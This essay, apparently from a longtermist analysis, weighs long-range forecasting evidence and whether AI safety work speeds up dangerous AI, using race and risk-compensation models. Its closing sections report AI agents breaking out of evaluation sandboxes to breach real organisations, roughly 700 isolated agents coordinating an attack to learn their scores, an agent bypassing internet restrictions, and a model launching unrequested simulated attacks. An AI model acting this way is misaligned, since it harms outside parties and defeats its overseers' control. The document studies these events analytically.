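In *The Learning Trap*, Pandori (2026) tries to test the practical case for best guesses by simulating agents who act on them and agents who treat options as incomparable. In one model, agents have a fixed amount of time to explore unfamiliar options and then use whichever works best. A critic granted that, with enough time, exploring would do better than staying with familiar options, but pointed out that we don't know how much time we have and that exploring could do harm in the meantime. A donor also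 learns nothing from exploring if she never sees the results.

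## What forecasting records and past interventions show

A donor who acts on her best guess about how to help the far future would like to know how good her guesses are, but she never gets a record that would show her. Weather forecasters get one because they learn by the next evening whether it rained. After a few thousand forecasts, they know how often it rains when they put the chance at 70%.

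### Why feedback is poor

Forecasts of ten years or more are hard to study. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) explains that the ideal method would be a series of experiments, each of which would take at least ten years to produce a result. He looked at old forecasts instead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, and the information needed to check a precise one can be hard to find. He adds that most arguments on the subject are anecdotes, with optimists listing forecasts that look prescient and pessimists listing failures. Tarsney mentions one failure by the physicist Albert Michelson, who predicted in the 1890s that future progress in physics would come in the sixth decimal place. Quantum theory and relativity soon followed. But Tarsney warns against reading much into a few hand-picked cases.

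We can also check forecasts against only one history. There was no nuclear war between 1997 and 2022, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) note in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* that we can't tell whether the annual risk was 5% and we were lucky, or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for those 25 years was 28%, so someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely should still assign a probability of about 22% to the higher one.

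Long-term interventions also have no control group. A donor who paid for arms-control talks in 1997 knows that no nuclear war followed, but not whether the talks helped prevent one.

Donors therefore tend to measure something they can observe sooner, such as the number of governments that adopt a policy, and this can mislead them. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were known to predict death. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo. The researchers had a control group and discovered the mistake within a few years, but nobody could check in the same way whether something measured today predicts the state of the world in a thousand years.

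### Forecasts of events

A few forecasts made decades ago could all be scored by 2022. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, after at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question, and also how likely various countries' borders were to change. Some of the forecasters were specialists on these subjects.

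Tetlock and colleagues mainly used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happened and 0.81 if it didn't. The table compares the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other gives every case the same probability of change, equal to how often change occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

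| Subject | Years ahead | Predicting no change | Using the actual frequency | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

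Looking 25 years ahead, the specialists on nuclear weapons gave an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country declared itself a nuclear power and 9% to the cases where it didn't. A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports that their lead over other forecasters grew with the time horizon. On borders, the specialists had no advantage, although both groups beat the simple rules.

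This is good but narrow evidence that people can sometimes forecast accurately 25 years ahead. Of the countries on the list, only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters "a sporting chance", and they admit that the period was placid. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on their work, describes the study's horizons as medium-term.

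The ranking of forecasters can also depend on luck. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the others at 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If there had been a nuclear war by 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. The two groups gave almost the same answers for the next hundred years, 40% and 42%, so their records don't help us choose between them.

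Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested statistical models over longer periods, using annual data on ten economic variables, with up to 18 countries for each. They found that some simple models were reasonably well calibrated up to 25 years ahead but not 50. A forecast is well calibrated if, for instance, its 80% ranges contain the true figure about 80% of the time. But those ranges can still be too wide to help much with planning, as when the range for a country's average income runs from half its present level to four times that level.

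Forecasters have also made large errors over much shorter periods on AI, which matters a great deal to longtermists. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI about a 9% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and people with outstanding forecasting records gave it about 2%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. One surprise doesn't prove that a probability was wrong, but it is evidence against forecasts this low.

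Tarsney suggests that the forecasts longtermists need may be unusually hard to make because donors look for problems that are important, neglected and tractable. Other people will probably try to influence an important problem later. If it is neglected now, we have little idea how they will do so, and if it is tractable, they may succeed. We can confidently predict that humanity won't die out from forgetting to drink water, but only because nobody neglects drinking.

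David Bernard and Eva Vivalt wrote a chapter on the prospects of forecasting the far future for *Essays on Longtermism*. According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an essay responding to it, they argue that incomplete data and nonlinear change, in which small causes can have large effects, make forecasting difficult even decades or centuries ahead.

### Forecasts of an intervention's effects

A donor needs to forecast a programme's effects, and someone who is good at predicting events may be bad at this. A specialist who correctly expected North Korea to build a bomb might have had no idea whether sanctions would delay it. There is very little evidence on how well people forecast long-term effects, because a good test needs a control group as well as a long wait.

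Bernard provides some in Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, a report for a research organisation that compares ways of doing good. He used eight randomised trials of programmes in poorer countries, including cash grants, psychotherapy and deworming, that had followed people for between 5 and 20 years. He predicted the later results from the earlier ones and compared his predictions with what the trials actually found. His method has three steps:

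1. Take a separate set of people whose lives researchers have followed for years. Build a statistical model that predicts a later outcome, such as income, from earlier ones, such as health and schooling.
2. Apply the model to the early outcomes of the people in the trial.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the control group from the average for the treated group. The difference is the forecast effect.

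The forecasts were slightly too pessimistic on average, and Bernard corrected them for this bias. He then measured how much the remaining error grew with the number of years between the latest data used and the result being forecast. It grew so slowly that he couldn't rule out zero growth.

He uses this result and the formula from Thorstad's discussion of unreliable forecasts to estimate how much weight to give a forecast. We multiply the forecast by this weight to get our best estimate, and the weight shrinks as the error grows.

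The next table illustrates this with a forecast gain of 100 lives. It assumes that the effects we thought possible averaged zero and had a standard deviation of 100 lives, with their variance scaled to 1. The last column shows when the error would become that large if it kept growing at the rate Bernard considers most likely.

| Error variance | Weight | Best estimate | Chance of doing any good | Years ahead |
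|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 lives | 76% | 62 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 10 lives | 54% | 561 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1 life | 50.4% | 6,168 |

Bernard calls it a heroic assumption that the error keeps growing at the same rate far beyond his 20 years of data. The weight could fall to 0.1 after 68 years if the growth speeds up, or after more than 13,000 years if it slows down. He also warns that trials with long follow-ups may be unusually predictable, and that forecasts about health and development may be a poor guide to those in other fields.

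The far future can matter a great deal despite this shrinking. *When decay meets stakes* argues that longtermism can remain reasonable if the stakes grow as our forecasts get worse. Later effects can dominate even if the stakes stay constant. If we forecast that a programme will save one life a year for a million years, Bernard's preferred estimate reduces the total from a million lives to about 600. About 60 of these are in the first century, so roughly 90% of the expected value comes later.

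This model keeps a forecast's sign because it starts from a neutral expectation. It also assumes that forecasts are right on average, which Bernard could ensure only because he already knew the trials' results. A donor can't ensure this for the far future, and her forecasts may become more biased the further ahead she looks. *Noise in Expectations* (de Silva and Thesmar, 2021) found that both the random error and the bias in analysts' forecasts of company earnings grew steadily with the time horizon.

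Suppose a donor forecasts a gain of 100 lives in 561 years, but people who make such forecasts overestimate by 120 lives on average. Correcting for this turns the forecast into a loss of 20 lives. Multiplying by 0.1 then leaves a loss of 2, compared with the gain of 10 she would expect without the correction. Nobody has results from which to estimate such a bias, so she can't know whether to make the correction.

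### How long effects last

The deworming trial, which had the longest follow-up in Bernard's data, provides some of the best evidence that an intervention can have lasting effects. In 1998 researchers began a programme at 75 primary schools in western Kenya, where some children received deworming drugs for two or three years longer than others. *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming* (Hamory et al., 2021) reports that the children treated for longer spent 14% more as adults and earned 13% more per hour. The gains were mostly among men and people who had been older when the programme began.

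In early results, the drugs improved school attendance but not test scores, so someone who used test scores to predict later earnings would probably have missed these benefits. The trial is strong evidence only because some children had less treatment than others, which allowed a comparison, and it covers just 20 years.

To look further back, economists compare places instead of people, as in the studies of bombing, the slave trade and the plough that Thorstad discusses. Morgan Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, argues that many apparent effects of distant history may be statistical accidents. Neighbouring places tend to have similar climates, religions and incomes. Suppose a study covers 50 districts in the north of a country, which once had a certain kind of landlord, and 50 in the south, which didn't. If the north is poorer today, the study seems to have 100 pieces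 of evidence that the landlords did lasting damage. But the districts within each region may be alike for many other reasons, so the study has closer to two pieces of evidence than 100.

Kelly re-examined 27 studies from leading journals that used historical variables to explain present-day differences between places. He replaced the historical variable with random numbers, generated so that nearby places had similar values, and these often explained the differences better than the real history did. This makes it harder to say how often distant events had lasting effects, though it doesn't show that they had none. Even a sound study of this kind would show only that an effect lasted, and a donor also needs to know whether anyone could have predicted it.

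### The Einstein–Szilard letter

Sometimes we can't tell whether an intervention did more good than harm, even decades later. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of atomic bombs. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, proposed the letter because he was afraid that Germany would build such a bomb first.

Chemists in Berlin had discovered only the previous December that uranium atoms could be split. Szilard and Einstein told Roosevelt that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium would probably soon be possible, and that this might lead to extremely powerful bombs, though perhaps too heavy for aircraft to carry. They also reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. They asked the government to keep in touch with physicists, secure a supply of uranium and speed up research.

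Roosevelt received the letter in October and set up a committee, which began with $6,000 for materials. Progress was slow until 1941, when British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible. The United States started a full-scale project the next year. Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, but the Allies weren't sure of this until late in the war. In August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered, the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki and killed more than 100,000 people. Szilard had organised a petition against using the bombs on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

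People still disagree about the letter's net effect because they disagree about several other questions:

- **How much did it change?** The British research might have led to an American project at about the same time anyway. If so, the letter made little difference, for good or ill.
- **What would have happened without the American bomb?** The war with Japan might have lasted longer and killed more people, or Japan might have surrendered soon anyway. Another country might also have built the first bomb.
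- **What have nuclear weapons done since?** They may have prevented a third world war between the great powers. They may also have exposed humanity to a large risk of catastrophe that it has so far been lucky enough to escape.

The last question may matter most, and it depends on the annual risk of nuclear war. Tetlock and colleagues say we can't work out that risk from a single run of history. If it has been 5% a year, a decision that hastened the development of nuclear weapons could have been terrible even though the worst hasn't happened. If it has been a billion times smaller, the weapons may have kept the peace at little risk.

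Szilard and Einstein had good reason to write the letter, because a Nazi monopoly on atomic bombs would have been a catastrophe. Their main fear turned out to be mistaken, but they couldn't have known this in 1939. By the time the truth emerged, they could no longer stop the project they had helped to start. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left it in 1944 after learning that Germany wasn't building a bomb, but the work continued.

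### The record of reversed judgements

DiGiovanni argues that altruists often discover considerations that reverse their earlier judgements, and that we should therefore expect more such discoveries. One of his examples is technological progress, which seems to have made people much better off but could do harm if its main effect now is to speed up AI, leaving less time to make AI safe. He adds that faster progress in AI might instead reduce the danger, which would reverse the judgement again.

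Altruists have also repeatedly found larger groups to care about. A donor might start by giving to reduce poverty, then learn that farmed animals outnumber people, that wild animals outnumber farmed ones, and that future beings could outnumber them all. At each stage, the new group might gain or lose more from a donation than everyone the donor had considered before.

New evidence can reverse a judgement about a programme without revealing any new harm. Suppose a donor expects a programme to produce 10 units of benefit and 2 units of harm through side effects. If she learns that the benefit will be only 1 unit, she should expect the programme to do net harm.

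DiGiovanni lists the reversals but not the judgements that have held up, so his examples don't show how common reversals are. Muehlhauser made the same complaint about anecdotes in the debate on forecasting. Some of the reversals may also be mistaken, as the dispute about AI progress illustrates. And discovering a larger group to care about may change which programme a donor thinks is best without making her old one harmful.

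In a simple model, a donor's judgement is right given what she knows, but she hasn't yet discovered some important considerations. Each has the same independent chance of reversing the judgement. A second reversal cancels the first, so she is right if the number of reversals is even.

| Considerations still undiscovered | Chance she is right if each has a 2% chance of reversing the judgement | Chance she is right if each has a 10% chance |
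|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% |
| 5 | 91% | 66% |
| 10 | 83% | 55% |
| 20 | 72% | 50.6% |

The donor can still be fairly confident if few important considerations are left to find, but she would do hardly better than a coin toss if there are many and each could easily reverse her judgement. DiGiovanni can fairly reply that we don't know which case we are in. His examples are good evidence against being 95% sure about a complicated programme, but they don't show that we should have no opinion. An asteroid survey probably has fewer undiscovered considerations than an attempt to change how governments handle a new technology.

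### What early results can test

As with geoengineering research, a donor may be able to test some of the steps by which a programme is supposed to work. One example is a programme to detect new pandemics early.

| Step | How she could test it |
|---|---|
| The system detects outbreaks sooner | Install it in some cities, chosen at random, and compare them with others |
| Governments act on the warnings | See what they do in ordinary outbreaks |
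| Fewer people fall ill | Compare the size of outbreaks over several years |
| A pandemic is less likely to cause extinction | No direct test |
| The long-run future is better | No test |

The first three steps are worth testing. If the system doesn't detect outbreaks sooner, or governments ignore the warnings, she can stop paying for it. She may also discover side effects, such as health ministries cutting other precautions because they trust the new system. But no pandemic has caused human extinction, so she has to assume that what works in ordinary outbreaks would also work in the worst ones. She also won't learn from another few years of data whether preventing extinction makes the long-run future better.

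Suppose, with invented figures, that these tests raise her confidence from 60% to 95% that the system reduces the risk of extinction, and that the system increases the risk if it doesn't reduce it. She is also 55% sure that reducing the risk would make the long-run future better, and thinks that increasing it would have the opposite effect. If the two questions are independent, her confidence that the programme does good in the long run rises from 51% to 54.5%. Even perfect evidence that the system reduces the risk couldn't raise it above 55%. If she were only 45% sure that reducing the risk would make the future better, the same tests would lower her confidence in the programme from 49% to 45.5%.

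## Whether AI safety work can increase the danger

The donor who paid for pandemic detection could test whether her system found outbreaks sooner, but someone who funds AI safety work often has no such test. Critics doubt that the work lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe at all. Some think it speeds up AI, so that powerful systems arrive before researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what its makers intend. Others share DiGiovanni's worry that it makes AI companies complacent.

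### The cost of losing time

Suppose a research programme cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and each month of preparation before dangerous AI arrives cuts it by 0.2 points. If the programme also makes dangerous AI arrive 5 months sooner, the lost preparation adds 5 × 0.2 = 1 point of risk, which cancels the programme's benefit. If dangerous AI arrives 6 months sooner, the programme causes a net increase in risk of 0.2 points. The table shows how the result depends on how much each month of preparation reduces the risk.

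| Risk removed by a month of preparation | Months of acceleration that cancel the programme's benefit | Change in risk if AI arrives 3 months sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 20 | −0.85 points |
| 0.2 points | 5 | −0.4 points |
| 0.5 points | 2 | +0.5 points |

A month's delay could lower or raise the risk, and the size of the effect is hard to estimate. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which slower progress has two opposite effects. Safety researchers have longer to work before AI reaches each new level of capability, but the world also spends longer at each level, with systems that might cause a disaster at any time. If a month's delay removes 0.3 points of risk through extra knowledge and adds 0.1 through extra exposure, the net reduction is the 0.2 points in the example. If exposure adds 0.4 points instead, delay raises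 the risk by 0.1 points, and acceleration would lower it. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety work achieves, so the model's figure for this comes from a judgement about the overall level of risk.

The value of slowing down also depends on when it happens. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal.

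If he is right, a programme's effect depends on which months it removes. Suppose dangerous AI is 48 months away, and each of the first 24 months lowers the risk by 0.02 points and each of the last 24 by 0.38, so the average is still 0.2. Shortening the early period by 5 months adds 0.1 points of risk, while shortening the late period by 5 months adds 1.9. Overall, the programme in our example would lower the risk by 0.9 points in the first case and raise it by 0.9 in the second.

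### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known argument about acceleration concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate an AI system's answers, and developers train the system to give answers that people would rate highly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which became very popular after its release in November 2022.

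Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defends this work. He never expected simple human feedback to be enough, because people can't always tell whether an action is good, and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But he thought researchers would struggle to work on those problems until someone had put the basic method into practice. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same techniques.

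He gives several reasons why he thinks the work did little to speed up AI. Few people do safety research and they aren't trying to accelerate anything, so they should account for only a small part of total progress. Companies would have adopted human feedback or some cruder substitute anyway once they needed it. He also thinks that avoiding the work would have caused problems later, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested in a rush. His "wild" guess is that his work on human feedback and early language models sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, which brought powerful AI a few days closer.

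A critic replied that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and added about $10 billion to investment in AI. The critic held that human feedback accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano thought people were mainly reacting to a free, easy-to-use chatbot and to progress they hadn't noticed before. In his view, developers could have achieved much the same effect by training the model on examples of good conversations.

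Christiano's and the critic's estimates were closer than they had seemed, once the two agreed that the critic was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion a year. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 1–4 weeks, and the critic guessed 8–16 weeks. The next table converts these guesses into risk, using an invented figure of 0.2 points of risk per month.

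| Estimate | Time lost | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, on his own work | a few days | about 0.03 points |
| Christiano, on the release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 0.05–0.18 points |
| The critic, on ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 0.37–0.74 points |
| The critic, on the half he credits to human feedback | 4–8 weeks | 0.18–0.37 points |

On these figures, even using the critic's estimate, research on human feedback was worthwhile if it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.4 points. But nobody has measured that benefit. ChatGPT also drew more companies into the race, including large ones that the critic considered less careful than the laboratories already in it. He was more worried about this effect, which the table leaves out. More rivals could make it harder to slow down later, when Amodei and Christiano both expect time to be most useful.

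The two sides also disagreed about what would have happened without the research. The critic pointed out that ChatGPT came out long after GPT-3, and that he knew of no independent laboratory that had built its own system for training on human feedback in the meantime. He also cited the erratic behavior of a chatbot Microsoft released in early 2023 as evidence that the substitutes for this training were much worse, since outsiders believed Microsoft had trained the chatbot without human feedback. Others answered that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly.

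If other people would soon have done the same research, Christiano's work did little to speed up AI, but it also did less for safety, because those people would have produced most of the same knowledge. The critic complained that supporters used to claim nobody else would do this work and now said somebody would have. Christiano answers that doing it early let researchers start sooner on the next problem. He concedes that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on models as small as GPT-3, so researchers might have done better to wait.

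### Safety-minded people who start AI companies

Christiano thought there was a better case against safety-minded people who had helped to train language models. Safety-minded people helped start several of the leading AI companies. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

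*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives Amodei's reasons for starting Anthropic. He believes the danger from AI depends heavily on how developers build it. A careful company could publish safety techniques for others to copy. It could also attract talented people by behaving responsibly, which would put pressure on its rivals to do the same. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it could let Anthropic make the overall risk lower than if the company didn't exist. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

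One of Friederich's examples of backfire is the attempt to outcompete less careful developers. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), models how this could happen. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that a team's level of precautions, s, ranges from 0 to 1 and equals its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, and that a disaster destroys everything of value.

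The teams also differ in enmity (e), or how much they mind losing. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and seeing another team win safely is worth 1 − e, so at an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of a rival by a gap of d. The rival can win only by cutting its own precautions to just below s − d, so the most it can expect from winning is s − d. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e) × s. It will therefore undercut the leader if

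**s > d / e**

To stay ahead, the leader must keep its precautions no higher than the gap divided by the rival's enmity (d / e). If the gap is 0.4 and the rival's enmity is 1, the leader chooses precautions of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger, and that the danger also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

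Suppose a safety-minded company joins the race, 0.1 behind the leader. The last column extends the model by assuming that the newcomer also finds a way to halve the cost of precautions and shares it with everyone.

| Newcomer | Risk of disaster | Risk if precautions also cost half as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | – |
| Enmity of 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 80% | 60% |
| Enmity of 0.2 | 60% | 20% |

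A newcomer that badly wants to win greatly increases the danger, because the leader now has a close rival and can't take many precautions without falling behind. One that would rather lose than cut corners does no harm if the leader knows this, and does a great deal of good if it also makes safety easier to achieve. Much of the disagreement about Anthropic is therefore about how strongly it wants to win, what its rivals believe about that, and how much its research helps them. A newcomer could also lower the risk by building a large lead, but *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that US companies at the frontier are "rarely more than a few months apart".

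*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and people also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This suggests that a careful company could make its rivals more reckless by overtaking them, but the experiment used a simple game and did not measure how often real companies react that way.

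Amodei supports the idea of a race to the top with his experience of hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. He has an obvious interest in believing this, and outsiders can't easily check his claim. In a more public example, Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators access like that of employees, and OpenAI soon promised the same.

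In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls this an excellent commitment but says that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect trade secrets. He objects that Anthropic has encouraged its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that its safety standard is still far too low to make this trade-off worthwhile.

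Google had the money and much of the technology to build similar systems without OpenAI and Anthropic, and it probably would have done so eventually, but we don't know how much later or how carefully. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic can't defend their decision only by saying that powerful AI was coming anyway, because if their companies changed nothing, they also did no good. They must have improved how developers build AI by enough to outweigh the harm of hastening its arrival. This can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened if they had stayed out.

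### Slowing down from the front

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because in July a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that every leading company give independent evaluators access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

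Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If each month of delay lowers the risk by 0.2 points, 12 to 24 months would lower it by 2.4 to 4.8 points, much more than the research programme in our example. The monthly figure may be too low for months so close to the danger.

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* (2026). Lotz reports that the main aims were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei suggested that the law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days,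 according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The same article quotes a congressman who wants to ban superintelligent AI instead.

At our invented rate, postponing dangerous AI by six weeks would remove about 0.28 points of risk. But a six-week delay at one company might not postpone it at all. If a rival would have built dangerous AI first anyway, a delay at Anthropic helps only by making Anthropic's own model safer or by persuading others to wait.

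Some critics see the call for a slowdown as an admission that Anthropic helped create the problem. Amodei thinks the company's record vindicates its strategy, despite many mistakes, and that a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable. His position is consistent if early progress did little harm and a company needs to be at the frontier to influence the pace, but it looks weaker if the competition Anthropic joined is now the main reason nobody can stop for long without falling behind.

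### Safer systems and heavier use

In the race model, making precautions easier always reduces the danger, because teams respond by taking more of them. But it can raise the total risk if companies respond in other ways, such as using AI more widely or developing it faster. Economists call this risk compensation, and the usual example is a driver who goes faster because he is wearing a seat belt. Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and colleagues have studied the same possibility in models where AI developers choose how much performance and how much safety to aim for.

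If each use of an AI system carries a small risk, the total is roughly the risk per use times the number of uses. Suppose a new technique halves the risk per use and companies then use AI 2.5 times as much. The total risk rises by 25%, since 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. The table also shows what happens if companies believe the technique has halved the risk when it has cut the risk by only a tenth.

| Growth in use | Change in total risk if risk per use really halves | Change if it falls by only 10% |
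|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | −25% | +35% |
| 2 times | none | +80% |
| 2.5 times | +25% | +125% |

If the technique works as well as companies think, total risk rises only if use more than doubles. Even then, the extra use may not be a mistake, because people also benefit from it. A mistake is more likely if the companies get most of the benefit while everyone else bears most of the risk, or if the risk is of extinction, which would take away a very long future. If the technique works less well than the companies think, a modest increase in use is enough to do harm.

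Research on AI races doesn't suggest that companies would usually cancel out the whole benefit of safety work by speeding up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models companies that choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. When safety work becomes 25% more productive, racing companies raise that share from 50% to 61%, and the risk of disaster falls only to 66%. If companies always run at full speed, the same improvement cuts the risk from 75% to 63%. If all companies follow a common rule, they also speed up a little, but the risk starts much lower and falls from 5.8% to 4.9%.

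The same model covers rules that force every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety. Racing companies then devote the remaining three quarters to research, and the risk still falls to 53.6%. These results assume, among other things, that companies can't choose their own level of safety effort. No one has measured how much more widely or quickly real companies deploy AI when it becomes safer.

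### Looking safe

Companies are more likely to overestimate a safety technique if they measure safety badly. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared many models' scores on standard safety tests, or benchmarks, with their scores on tests of general capability. More capable models scored higher on many of the safety benchmarks. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, and a donor who funded work on those benchmarks might mainly help make AI more capable.

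The study measured the correlation but didn't show that anyone had taken more risks because of it. Some kinds of safety may also really improve with capability, since a system that understands a request better will make fewer dangerous mistakes.

Later tests show that more capable models aren't reliably safer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with some of its safeguards switched off. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that Astra carried out a simulated attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. A safety benchmark whose scores rose with general capability would have rated Astra safer than Sol.

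Promises can also mislead people. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models become more powerful. Until February 2026, the policy also included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had made its caution depend on its competitive position, as the participants in the race experiment did.

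Anyone who supported Anthropic or opposed stricter laws because of the pledge was relying on a promise that the company could withdraw, and did. Invented figures show how such a promise might do harm. Suppose a law would cut the risk by 2 points, and the pledge lowers the chance of passing it from 30% to 20%. The pledge then adds 0.2 points of risk on average. If the pledge itself would cut the risk by 0.3 points but has only a 50% chance of lasting, it removes 0.15 points on average, so the world would be slightly safer without it. The pledge might equally have made a law more likely by showing legislators that such a rule was practical. We don't know what legislators would have done if the pledge had never existed.

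Mowshowitz has a similar doubt about the risk reports that companies now publish. He finds them valuable and often alarming, but doesn't see how a law could set requirements for them that a determined company would find hard to game. Amodei wants independent auditors to check such reports, and says nobody should regard self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

### When the tests did damage

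Developers test whether their models could help with serious crimes or act dangerously on their own, so they can add safeguards before release. In 2026 some of these tests harmed outsiders.

In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were supposed to be in a sealed environment, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations and that the incidents dated back to April.

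The same month, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

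These breaches did happen, so we don't have to guess at an alternative history to identify the harm, which was fairly small. Amodei says that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable group of agents with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6–12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet.

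The incidents gave companies a reason to act before that. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside organisations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, after another agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models and shelved a planned release. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is weaker evidence because, according to Lotz, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it.

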